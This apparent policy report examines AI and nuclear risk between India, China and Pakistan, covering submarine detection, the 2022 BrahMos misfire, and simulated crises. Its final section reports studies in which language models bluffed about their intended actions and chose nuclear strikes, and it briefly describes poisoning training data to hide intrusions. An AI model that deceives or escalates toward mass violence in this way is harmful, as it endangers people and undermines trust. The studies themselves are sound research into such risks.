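1 − e^(−area searched/total area).

| Submarine and software | Detection range | Northern area only | Whole Bay |
|---|---|---|---|
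| Noisy, ordinary software | 5 km | 38% | 5% |
| Noisy, learned software | 10 km | 62% | 10% |
| Quiet, ordinary software | 0.5 km | 5% | 0.5% |
| Quiet, learned software | 1 km | 9% | 1% |

In this example, better software at most doubles the chance of finding a submarine. A longer-range missile that lets the submarine patrol the whole Bay of Bengal cuts that chance by a factor of six to nine, and a quieter submarine cuts it by a factor of about seven to ten. India is developing the K-5, with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, which could reach Beijing from nearly all of the Bay. In the meantime, India could accept a less important target such as Chongqing, one of China's largest cities, which is within 3,500 kilometres of almost the entire Bay.

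A single detection would not be enough to destroy the submarine. A drone has to surface or use a slow sound link to report what it heard. If reporting and responding take six hours, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres. To disarm India at sea, China would have to track every submarine on patrol until it was ready to attack them all.

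The example also leaves out the Indian ships and aircraft that drones would meet off India's coast. Batteries limit how long the drones can keep moving. The Ganges and Brahmaputra make the top layer of the northern Bay of Bengal less salty, which bends sound in ways that change with the seasons. This could hide a submarine or help a well-placed listener, so a searcher would need good local measurements.

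There are no public measurements of how noisy India's submarines are. Peri describes Arihant as a technology demonstrator, and a country's first nuclear submarine is unlikely to be among the quietest. Singh adds that the boats differ in size, which could help a rival identify from satellite images which one has sailed and match it with sound recordings collected over time. He suggests varying patrol lengths and crew schedules to make this harder.

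He also warns that China could tow sonar behind ships or launch underwater drones from ports in Myanmar or Bangladesh, though he does not report that it has done either. He proposes surrounding the missile submarine with other vessels. These would reveal its approximate position, but a hostile submarine would have to come within 20 to 50 kilometres to fire a torpedo, risk being heard, and then identify the missile submarine among the other vessels.

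India may not have enough vessels to escort its missile submarines. It has 17 conventional submarines, many of them near retirement, and does not expect its first home-built nuclear attack submarine until 2036–37. A leased Russian one should arrive by 2028. China already has more than 60 submarines, at least 12 of them nuclear-powered. Singh thinks diesel-electric submarines make limited escorts because they have to come up periodically. Peri is more positive because they are quiet and suit coastal waters. Both could be right about a short patrol near the Indian coast, where a diesel-electric submarine may be hard to hear for days but still has to recharge its batteries.

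AI is therefore more likely to erode the safety of Indian submarines than to end it, at least while India keeps improving its missiles and making its submarines quieter. There is no public evidence that AI has helped any country track an Indian missile submarine.

### China, India and Pakistan

China's six missile submarines now carry missiles with a range of more than 10,000 kilometres, and China is close to keeping one submarine on patrol at all times. India's K-4 and K-5 submarine-launched missile programmes make most sense as a response to China, since its land-based missiles can already reach all of Pakistan. But a K-4 launched from the northern Bay of Bengal could reach Islamabad as well as Beijing, so Pakistan cannot ignore it.

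Pakistan's response depends heavily on China. *Pakistan's first Chinese submarine set to boost naval capability* (Pasricha, 2026) describes Chinese supplies as central to Pakistan's military modernisation, with both countries watching India. India's missile submarines do not fully explain the Hangor order, because Pakistan also needs attack submarines to protect its ports and threaten Indian shipping. Pakistan signed the deal a year before Arihant entered service, though well after India had launched the submarine.

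*Pakistan rattles India with new Chinese-built stealth submarine* (Siow, 2026) reports that Pakistan is signalling it can again challenge India on its eastern flank, which includes the Bay of Bengal. India would have to consider that a Pakistani submarine there might be hunting an Indian missile submarine, perhaps with Chinese data, even if it was only looking for warships. Swaminathan has called Pakistan's first Hangor-class submarine a "challenge" and said the Indian navy is watching it closely. India may respond by building more attack submarines, which could also threaten Pakistan's Babur-3 missile submarines and China's submarines in the Indian Ocean.

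China also reacts to India's submarines. After India's Arighaat entered service, the Chinese newspaper Global Times lectured India on using such submarines responsibly, according to ThePrint. India, China and Pakistan can each describe their next submarine as defensive, even as it gives one of the others a reason to build its own.

### Whether a safer Indian force makes Pakistan safer

In Schelling's model, India becomes less likely to act on a false warning when its own weapons are safer. This benefits Pakistan, but probably only slightly. Pakistan could not have destroyed India's roughly 190 warheads in a surprise attack even if India had no submarines, so India already had little reason to panic about Pakistan. The submarines matter more for India's fear of China.

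The added risk to Pakistan depends on what India does with its other missiles. In counting the missiles India would need for a disarming strike, Rajagopalan set aside 20 for China. If submarines covered China instead, India could in principle aim those 20 at Pakistan, enough for ten more targets at two missiles each. India could also use the submarines themselves for a first strike. Kristensen and Korda warn that deploying advanced sea-launched missiles close to another state's coast can be destabilising because it cuts warning time. Singh would welcome several warheads on each Indian submarine missile to guarantee retaliation, but Pakistani planners would also see more warheads available for a surprise attack.

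A more secure force might also make Indian leaders more willing to order conventional strikes like those of May 2025, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. That would leave Pakistan at less risk of a panicked Indian nuclear attack but at more risk of a deliberate conventional one. Both effects are slight today because India has only about 12 warheads for its submarines' short-range missiles, and these may be at sea only occasionally. The effects will grow once the K-4 missile is in service. Pakistan will have more reason to worry if India combines the K-4 with accurate warheads and patrols in the Arabian Sea than if the submarines stay in the Bay of Bengal.

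## The BrahMos missile fired by mistake in 2022, and the safety of command systems

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging some property but killing nobody. No public information suggests that AI played any part. The accident is still relevant to AI in command systems because officers in both countries had to act within a few minutes on incomplete information.

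### What Pakistan tracked

*Flying Under The Radar* (Federation of American Scientists, 2022) gives the fullest public reconstruction of the flight. Pakistan's air force first detected the missile at 6:43:43 pm Pakistan time, 104 kilometres inside India, near the town of Sirsa. The missile flew southwest for 70 to 80 kilometres, turned northwest and crossed the border at 6:46:45. It crashed at 6:50:29, after travelling 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace.

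A Pakistani military spokesman said the missile had come from Sirsa. Indian officials later said it came from near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away. FAS considers this more likely, because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. At nearly three times the speed of sound, the missile would have taken three to four minutes to fly from Ambala to Sirsa, so Pakistani radars probably missed about the first third of its flight.

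The missile flew roughly 450 kilometres, close to the limit of its range. Its average speed inside Pakistan was just under 2,000 kilometres an hour, well below the speed Pakistan reported when it first detected the missile. The missile may have run out of fuel.

The two countries also disagree about where the missile was heading. Pakistan thought it was originally heading for a firing range in Rajasthan. Indian defence sources said it was following the route it would have taken in a war, but that any target loaded in advance was not in danger. FAS suggests that the crew had loaded the turning points for the wartime route but no final target.

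Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down, and its military said the rules for doing so are different in peacetime. Several airliners were close to the missile's path, and India had not warned pilots. Pakistan then reportedly grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and kept front-line bases on alert until 14 March.

According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistan has not confirmed this.

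### Two days of silence and years in court

India said nothing publicly until 11 March, a day after Pakistan briefed reporters. It then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). On 15 March Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told parliament that the launch happened during maintenance and inspection, and that India "later learnt" where the missile had landed. He also called India's missile system very reliable, as Rediff (2022) reported.

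India did not use the hotline between the two armies. Bloomberg's sources said that air force officials instead shut down the missile systems to prevent further launches. This was a sensible first step, but it can't explain a two-day delay. Clary suggested in *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* (War on the Rocks) that India may not have known at first where the missile had gone, or may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice it or find the debris.

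Indian officials soon blamed human error. FAS notes that India had a financial reason to prefer this explanation, since it had agreed in January to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. But the later court papers support the human error explanation.

India dismissed three officers. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The Air Force gave its account in a reply that Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* dates to 29 March 2024. As part of the inspection, a convoy was due to move the missiles by road. Each missile had "combat connectors" that plugged into a junction box on the launcher. According to The Economic Times, the Air Force said these stayed connected, in breach of a March 2021 procedure. The Air Force also said that the rest of the crew knew this and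 failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing.

The connectors presumably carried the firing command, so unplugging them would have made a practice launch harmless. FAS cites Indian defence sources who said that someone would also have had to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes.

Sharma gave a different account in a filing described in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). He said that the procedure did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles after a health check, and that the commanding officer had changed the planned exercise from one missile to three without telling him. He also accused two other officers of ignoring safety pop-ups and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The Air Force called his allegations against the more senior of the two baseless, and said that Sharma was inside the launcher and saw what was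 happening.

The Delhi High Court does not appear to have published a ruling on which account is right. Its April 2025 order in *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025) noted that neither side had filed written submissions and postponed the case to September.

If Sharma is right about the pop-ups, the crew would have ignored a warning from software that detected the fault. A switch that physically blocks a launch during inspections would have been more useful and would not have required AI.

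Some Pakistanis do not believe the launch was an accident. The EurAsian Times describes a study from an Islamabad think tank that considers a deliberate launch most likely. But the missile hit nothing of military value, and a government lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that India "stood embarrassed before the international community", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. If Indian planners had wanted to test Pakistan's radars, they could have done so in less humiliating ways. The suspicion still matters, because in a crisis Pakistani officers would have only minutes to judge whether a launch was deliberate.

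### Why neither side escalated

Pakistan's military said the missile was "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain its intentions. The timing also helped keep the incident from escalating. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) points out that a ceasefire in Kashmir had held since February 2021, and that Pakistan was mostly concerned with its Afghan border and India with China.

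The missile may have carried a warhead. Bloomberg's sources said it did not arm itself because it never reached its intended destination, and the Air Force called it a "combat missile" in court papers. If it did carry a warhead, the calm afterwards depended more on luck than Pakistan's statement suggests.

Clary compared the accident with the 2019 crisis over Balakot, when India reportedly threatened missile strikes unless Pakistan returned a captured pilot. A BrahMos fired by mistake then would have looked like India carrying out its threat.

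The chance that an incoming missile is a deliberate attack depends heavily on the setting. Suppose, for illustration, that on an ordinary night the chance of a deliberate Indian missile strike is one in 100,000 and the chance of an accidental launch is one in 10,000. If a single missile arrives, the chance that it is an attack is only about 9 per cent.

During a crisis, the chance of a deliberate strike might rise to one in ten. Accidents would also become more likely, say one in 1,000, because crews would be tired and more missiles would be ready to fire. If a single missile arrived, there would then be a 99 per cent chance that it was an attack. Pakistani officers would be right to assume that it was, even though this would lead them to misread a real accident.

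A phone call from India might not convince Pakistan that a launch was an accident. Suppose India always reports a real accident, but would also claim an accident after one in ten deliberate strikes to delay Pakistan's response. On an ordinary night, a call would lower Pakistan's estimate of the chance of an attack from 9 to 1 per cent, but in a crisis it would lower it only from 99 to 91 per cent. Pakistan would then need other evidence, such as the absence of a second missile or a flight path that led nowhere important.

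Pakistan would also have less time to react to a low-flying BrahMos, which might not appear on a ground radar until about 45 seconds before impact. The 2022 missile flew high, which makes detection easier, and Pakistan tracked it for almost seven minutes. OHeraldo's *Moment of Crisis* reports that Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan in May 2025 was nuclear.

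### If software had made the decisions

Faster tracking software would have helped Pakistan in 2022. It could have detected that the object was already flying at high speed when it appeared, compared its path with known missile bases, and estimated that the launch point was probably further east. But better tracking cannot show whether a launch was intentional.

Automatic interception would have carried more risk, mainly because airliners were nearby. But an interceptor that hit the right object would have stopped the missile before it reached Mian Channu, even if the defenders did not know why it had been launched.

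Automatic retaliation would have been a disaster. Pakistan's officers reportedly held back because something seemed wrong, and they saw that the missile had done no serious damage only after it had landed. A program set to return fire immediately would have acted before that evidence existed. If it had aimed at the apparent launch site, it would also have attacked a place about 175 kilometres from the likely launch site.

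Human oversight would help only if the officer in charge could still question the software's output. Accidental launches between nuclear-armed rivals are so rare that a program trained to recognise attacks and exercises would have almost no examples of one. It might label a stray missile an attack with high confidence, and automation bias could then lead the officer to ignore signs of a mistake.

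### AI in Indian and Pakistani nuclear systems

Saalman's SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), found very little official information about India. The most useful document on Indian nuclear command dates from 2003 and states that only the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. A 2018 defence ministry announcement mentioned AI in nuclear warfare but gave no details. A 2022 ministry report on a wide range of military AI did not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the UN have refused to discuss the subject with Saalman.

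The survey therefore relies heavily on trade magazines, manufacturers and news reports, which are better at showing what a company sells or a laboratory is developing than what India's nuclear forces use. In the strongest example, the director of an Indian missile laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory was using AI to streamline the manufacture of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi.

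| Use | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Production and maintenance | AI in missile production; probably in systems that monitor the condition of new warships | No public evidence for nuclear forces |
| Surveillance | Fast image processing on Rafale jets; the army's targeting software | Investment in AI for surveillance and drones |
| Warning of attack | A few academic studies on missile defence | Air force work on threat recognition, with no known link to nuclear warning |
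| Launch decisions | No public evidence | No public evidence |

The surveillance entries mostly concern conventional forces. Saalman reports that software on India's Rafale jets can process airborne images up to 100 times faster than earlier versions. The Rafale can carry nuclear weapons, but this does not mean that AI helps plan nuclear missions. Another Indian product, Indrajaal, uses AI to protect sites such as nuclear installations from drones, which affects their security but not decisions to launch.

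Even less public information is available on Pakistan. In *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026), independent analyst Sahar Khan describes the Pakistani army's investment in AI for surveillance, cyber operations and drones. Khan writes that AI is not yet running nuclear launch systems in the region and that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for autonomous nuclear decisions.

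The lack of evidence is more reassuring about launch decisions than about warning. Leaders have good reason to keep the power to launch for themselves. But officers could adopt radar-filtering software as an ordinary air defence upgrade, and the filtered data could reach the people who advise on nuclear use.

### How AI could protect a command system

Intrusions are hard to detect mainly because networks record so many harmless events. Software might flag a maintenance computer that suddenly starts copying files from a command server at night. But if the network records a million harmless events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff must check 1,000 false alarms every day.

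Checking equipment is easier because a missile and its launcher have a limited number of normal states. Software could compare a launcher's wiring, location and orders to detect that a live missile is connected during an inspection. A simple programmed rule can catch a known combination like this one. Machine learning is more useful for gradual faults that nobody has written a rule for, such as a battery that drains slightly faster each week.

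Software can also compare sensors of different types. Suppose a ground radar and an airborne radar each give a false alarm on one night in 100 and miss 5 per cent of real missiles. If their errors are independent and the system raises an alarm only when both radars detect a missile, false alarms fall to one night in 10,000, but the system misses almost 10 per cent of real missiles. A government that worries more about a surprise attack than a false alarm may not accept this.

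Comparing sensors would not have changed much in 2022, because the missile was real. It would help more if a spoofed signal or a flock of birds looked like a missile.

### How AI could weaken one

Poisoned training data could hide an intrusion as well as a missile launcher. If an attacker slowly adds false records, the software may begin to classify the intrusion as normal activity. This may be harder for operators to notice than a crash, because everything still seems to work.

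False signals can also mislead a system that is working properly. The software may turn a fake radar echo or navigation signal into a clean track with a high confidence score. If it merges that signal with data from several other sensors, an officer may no longer be able to see that the whole picture depends on one doubtful source.

Every new program also gives attackers more to target, including its updates and suppliers. Khan warns that AI is speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities and improving spoofing methods. Even if an attacker never reached the nuclear command system, leaders who thought someone had tampered with their early-warning data might act quickly for fear of losing their ability to respond.

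Suspicion can do as much damage as a successful intrusion. A state that finds malware on a military communications network may not be able to tell espionage from preparation for an attack. The discovery could make it think a strike is more likely, even if the intruder only wanted to read messages.

### Known intrusions and alleged leaks

The best-known cyber incident at an Indian nuclear body involved a civilian power station. In October 2019 the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India confirmed that malware had infected a computer on the administrative network at the Kudankulam plant. It said this network was separate from the critical internal one. The incident shows that an intruder reached an organisation with good reason to protect itself, though not that anyone could enter India's nuclear weapons command.

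Two recent Indian cases involve alleged leaks by insiders. *BrahMos Espionage Case* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 India's Supreme Court took up Uttar Pradesh's appeal against the acquittal of a former BrahMos engineer in a case about information allegedly leaked to Pakistan. The other case concerns an air force wing commander, classified information and an alleged Pakistani operative. *Court asks police to expedite sanction to take cognisance of chargesheet* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in November a Delhi court urged police to speed up the official approval it needs to proceed.

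Both cases point to a weakness of intrusion detection, although neither is evidence of hacking and the engineer's acquittal stands unless the Supreme Court overturns it. When an employee opens files that the job requires, detection software treats this as normal activity, even if the employee later passes the files to someone else. Armed forces have good reason to hide successful intrusions, so the public record probably understates their number.

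### Testing the agreements against the accident

India and Pakistan have several agreements on missiles, airspace and nuclear safety, but most of them did not cover what happened on 9 March.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Relevance in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 non-attack agreement | No attacks on nuclear installations | None; the missile hit no such site |
| 1991 airspace agreement | Prompt investigation and notice after an accidental violation | Applied, but India waited |
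| 2005 missile-test agreement | Advance notice of ballistic missile tests | None; BrahMos is a cruise missile |
| 2007 accidents agreement | Immediate information about nuclear-related accidents | Doubtful; India treats BrahMos as conventional |
| Army hotline | A direct line between senior officers | Available but unused |

India and Pakistan signed the non-attack agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991, according to Akhtar and Neog's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024). They note that policy discussions elsewhere have rarely mentioned the agreement, even though Russia's attack on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in early 2022 showed the danger it is meant to prevent. The agreement has value in a war, but it does not require either country to report a stray missile.

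The notification form in the *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2005) covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea. Arms Control Today reported at the time that the agreement did not apply to cruise missiles, although Pakistan had tested its first one less than two months before the signing.

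Extending the agreement to cruise missiles would be worthwhile, but it would not have prevented this accident, as Clary acknowledged, because a country cannot give advance notice of a launch it does not intend. Notification could also make an accident look worse. If both countries announced every cruise missile test, an unannounced missile could not be a test, and an attack would be one of the few explanations left.

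India also has political reasons to refuse. The Stimson Center essay explains that treating cruise missiles like ballistic ones would undermine India's claim that its cruise missiles are not nuclear. An agreement prompted by the accident would look like a concession to Pakistan's criticism.

The 2007 agreement seems closer to the case. Daily Times' *Pakistan, India agree to extend treaty regarding nuclear weapons* describes a duty to exchange information immediately after a nuclear-related accident that could cause radioactive fallout or the outbreak of a nuclear war. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) announced an extension until 2022. Even if the agreement was still in force that March, India could say that it did not cover a conventional missile. Pakistan regards BrahMos as nuclear-capable,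 so the two governments could disagree about whether they had to exchange information just when they most needed to.

The 1991 airspace agreement does not have this problem. Clary points out that it requires each side to investigate an accidental violation promptly and inform the other's air force headquarters "without delay". On the public evidence, India did not do this. A new agreement would not have helped much if officials had treated it the same way.

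India and Pakistan also had enough telephone lines. In 2005 they agreed to set up a hotline between their foreign secretaries and upgrade the one between their directors-general of military operations, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). In February 2021 the two directors-general promised to use their hotline to resolve "any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding", and an accidental missile launch clearly fits that description. The same hotline carried the ceasefire agreement in May 2025, so it can work when both sides want to use it.

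India and Pakistan have been slow to add to these measures. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* counts four nuclear confidence-building agreements in 40 years, with none between 2007 and 2024.

### Positions on military AI

Governments have discussed rules for military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Saalman counts 58 signatories to the 2023 declaration and 63 countries supporting the 2024 one, which emphasises human control over nuclear weapons. Neither India nor China endorsed either declaration. China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but in a 2025 white paper it returned to a vaguer promise about "relevant weapon systems".

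In UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025, India argued that human judgement and oversight are essential. But it defined full autonomy as having no human involved at any stage of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. It also wanted to exclude both uncrewed vehicles and weapons already in use under human control or supervision. A rule on those terms would cover very little of what India used that month, and would not cover software that recommends targets to a commander.

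Pakistan has been among the more vocal supporters of a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Khan, while India prefers flexible, non-binding norms. Both positions fit the countries' interests, since India has more money to spend on the technology and Pakistan has more to gain from limits on it. Pakistan's interest in a treaty does not make its argument wrong, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover warning systems and decision-support software, which pose the more immediate problem for nuclear crises.

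### Pledges, pauses and a faster phone call

Khan proposes that both governments publicly promise to keep nuclear launches under meaningful human control. Retired Indian officers have made similar suggestions. Both governments would give up little by making this promise, since neither appears to want autonomous launch.

Nobody could verify a promise to keep command systems under human control. An inspector can count missiles, but would have to see secret software to know what a command system does, and an operator could change a setting after the inspector left. "Human control" could also mean a leader with an hour to question the evidence or an officer with 30 seconds to approve a recommendation. A more useful promise would also rule out preparing for a launch on a software warning alone. That would be just as hard to verify, but it would at least give each country's own officers a clear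 rule.

Khan also wants a dedicated channel for drone incidents, where the two militaries could explain what their systems had engaged, misidentified or mistaken for a real signal. This would be useful in a crisis where a drone swarm or a false radar track confused both sides. But a country that admits which signal fooled its radar shows its rival how to fool it. The two sides could partly avoid this by sharing only their conclusions, for example that a launch was unintended or that no further attack was under way. Either side could still lie, and judging by the earlier numbers, a message would probably be less convincing in a crisis. Messages would be more convincing if both sides had used the channel honestly in smaller incidents.

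A third proposal is an informal understanding not to carry out cyber operations against systems close to nuclear command. It has a similar problem with secrecy, because India and Pakistan would have to say roughly which networks they meant, and a list of them would help an attacker. Both countries would also find it hard to give up espionage, because each wants to know whether the other is preparing to strike.

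Khan's "pause-and-verify" rule needs less trust. It would require an automated air-defence system to get a second confirmation before expanding its list of targets during an unclear alert. The risk of pausing depends on which decision is delayed. With a BrahMos 45 seconds away, a ten-second delay could lose the only chance to intercept it. Waiting ten minutes before retaliating is much safer if enough weapons would survive to respond.

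Clary's suggestion of harmless default targets is also easy to adopt. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to aim their long-range missiles at the open ocean unless someone entered other coordinates. India and Pakistan could use empty parts of the Thar desert. Pakistan could not check India's settings, but India would still benefit because its missiles would be less likely to start a war by mistake. But crews would have to enter real targets before a war, so the protection would disappear as a crisis became serious.

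The easiest improvement would be a standing order to call the other side soon after any accidental launch, before investigators know the cause. A call within 15 minutes would have been too late to warn people in Mian Channu, but it could have reached Pakistan while its officers were deciding how to respond. It would also have revealed very little, since Pakistan's radars had already tracked the missile.

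## Simulated nuclear crises with AI models and human subjects

India and Pakistan have been through only a handful of nuclear crises, and there is no public evidence that AI advised anyone on nuclear use in any of them. Researchers therefore have to use simulations to study how AI might affect such decisions. Strategists have long used wargames because, as Panda and Reddie note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they have no nuclear wars between states to study.

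Some newer simulations use AI models as the players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had eight AI-run nations interact over 14 simulated days. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes to the point of using nuclear weapons.

### Twenty-one games between three models

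*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a later study from King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had 1,944 warheads and accurate missiles but a small army, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

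On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. Each then announced an action and chose what to actually do, without knowing the rival's choice. A model could bluff by announcing one action and choosing another. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities, with sanctions, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes in between. The models received descriptions of the options but not their ranking.

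The side that chose the more forceful option gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the affected model was told that this was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
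| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14%, both by accident | 7% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and both did in 95 per cent of games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses that figure for threats, but Payne gives the same percentage for tactical nuclear use. The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high because it counts every option ranked at or above a limited strike, including two that are only threats against cities. Payne records three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

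Threats seldom worked. Rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one.

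In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and the game's accident rule escalated them to full nuclear war. Gemini had forecast a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats.

The deadlines may not have caused all of this, because they came with different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. In one deadline scenario, each model was told that its rival was about to launch a massive nuclear strike, and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In Schelling's model, this made an attack by the rival look almost certain and waiting look far worse than striking first, so a player who believed the prompt had every reason to attack. Gemini chose full nuclear war in this scenario, the only time any model did so deliberately.

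Even this prompt did not always produce an attack. At one point in the same scenario, Claude de-escalated and wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for preparations to strike first, which is the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

### How the models explained their choices

Claude often cited reputation when explaining its actions. In one game it wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its high-level actions were more forceful than announced. Gemini described its unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait".

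GPT-5.2's output described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne suggests that this restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that such training raises the threshold for escalation without ruling it out. The 2024 wargame is consistent with this, since its most escalatory model was the only one without such training. But neither study could vary the training while keeping everything else the same.

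The models' explanations may not be what caused their choices. Payne had the models write their assessments before they chose, so the assessments were not excuses made up afterwards. But GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was getting worse and then did little about it.

Panda and Reddie think models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private.

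The rules of the game probably affected the results too. A model that held back lost territory to one that escalated. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring rewarded using one. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths, whereas an Indian prime minister considering a nuclear strike would have to think about losing Delhi.

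### Later tests with more models

No rerun of Payne's game with newer models appears to have been published, but in two studies from August 2026, researchers asked a wider range of models, including GPT-5.2, for advice in nuclear crises. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation. They asked each question five times and varied which country the model was advising.

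No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is much higher partly because he counted games rather than single answers, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. Payne's scoring and the way his crises built up over many turns may explain much of the rest of the gap.

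The country's name made a large difference:

| Country the model was advising | Nuclear threat or use, average of eight models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| India | 11.2% | 6.0% and 16.3% |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4% and 19.6% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9% and 34.6% |

Jensen and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, because Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. But if Panda and Reddie are right about public statements, the models may have learned Pakistan's deterrent messages rather than how its leaders would behave. An Indian officer who used such a model to predict Pakistan's next move could mistake those messages for intelligence and overestimate the chance of a nuclear attack.

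The answers also varied between runs, matching across all five on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) studied the same problem and included a scenario with France, Pakistan and a border dispute with India.

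*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of a prompt can also change a model's advice. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a board game where launching guaranteed victory and the rival could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs. Telling it to reason only in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

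Touchent did not test Hindi or Urdu, so the results cannot predict how India's planned military language model would respond. But the results suggest that its developers should test it in every language officers will use, and with small changes to the instructions.

### Automated nuclear threats

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether an automated launch system could make a nuclear threat more believable, since fear may stop a leader from ordering a strike but would not stop a computer from launching one. The same logic applies in a game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

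Three survey experiments in Britain covered 800 adults in 2023, about 1,060 adults in early 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) later that year. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. This first warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read an explicit nuclear threat, in which either President Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision or an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Each adult in the first two experiments read one version of the explicit threat, and the MPs read both.

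The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat that left Putin in control.

| | 800 adults | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | No significant difference |
| Opposition to defying the threat | 20% strongly opposed, compared with 11% | Support for defying it about 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | No significant difference |

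In the second survey of adults, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer clearly reduced support for defying it. Puzzlingly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates, or expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. The figures come from a preprint of the study, which the journal International Organization has since published, according to CERL's *Automation in nuclear launch systems may increase coercive power of nuclear weapons*.

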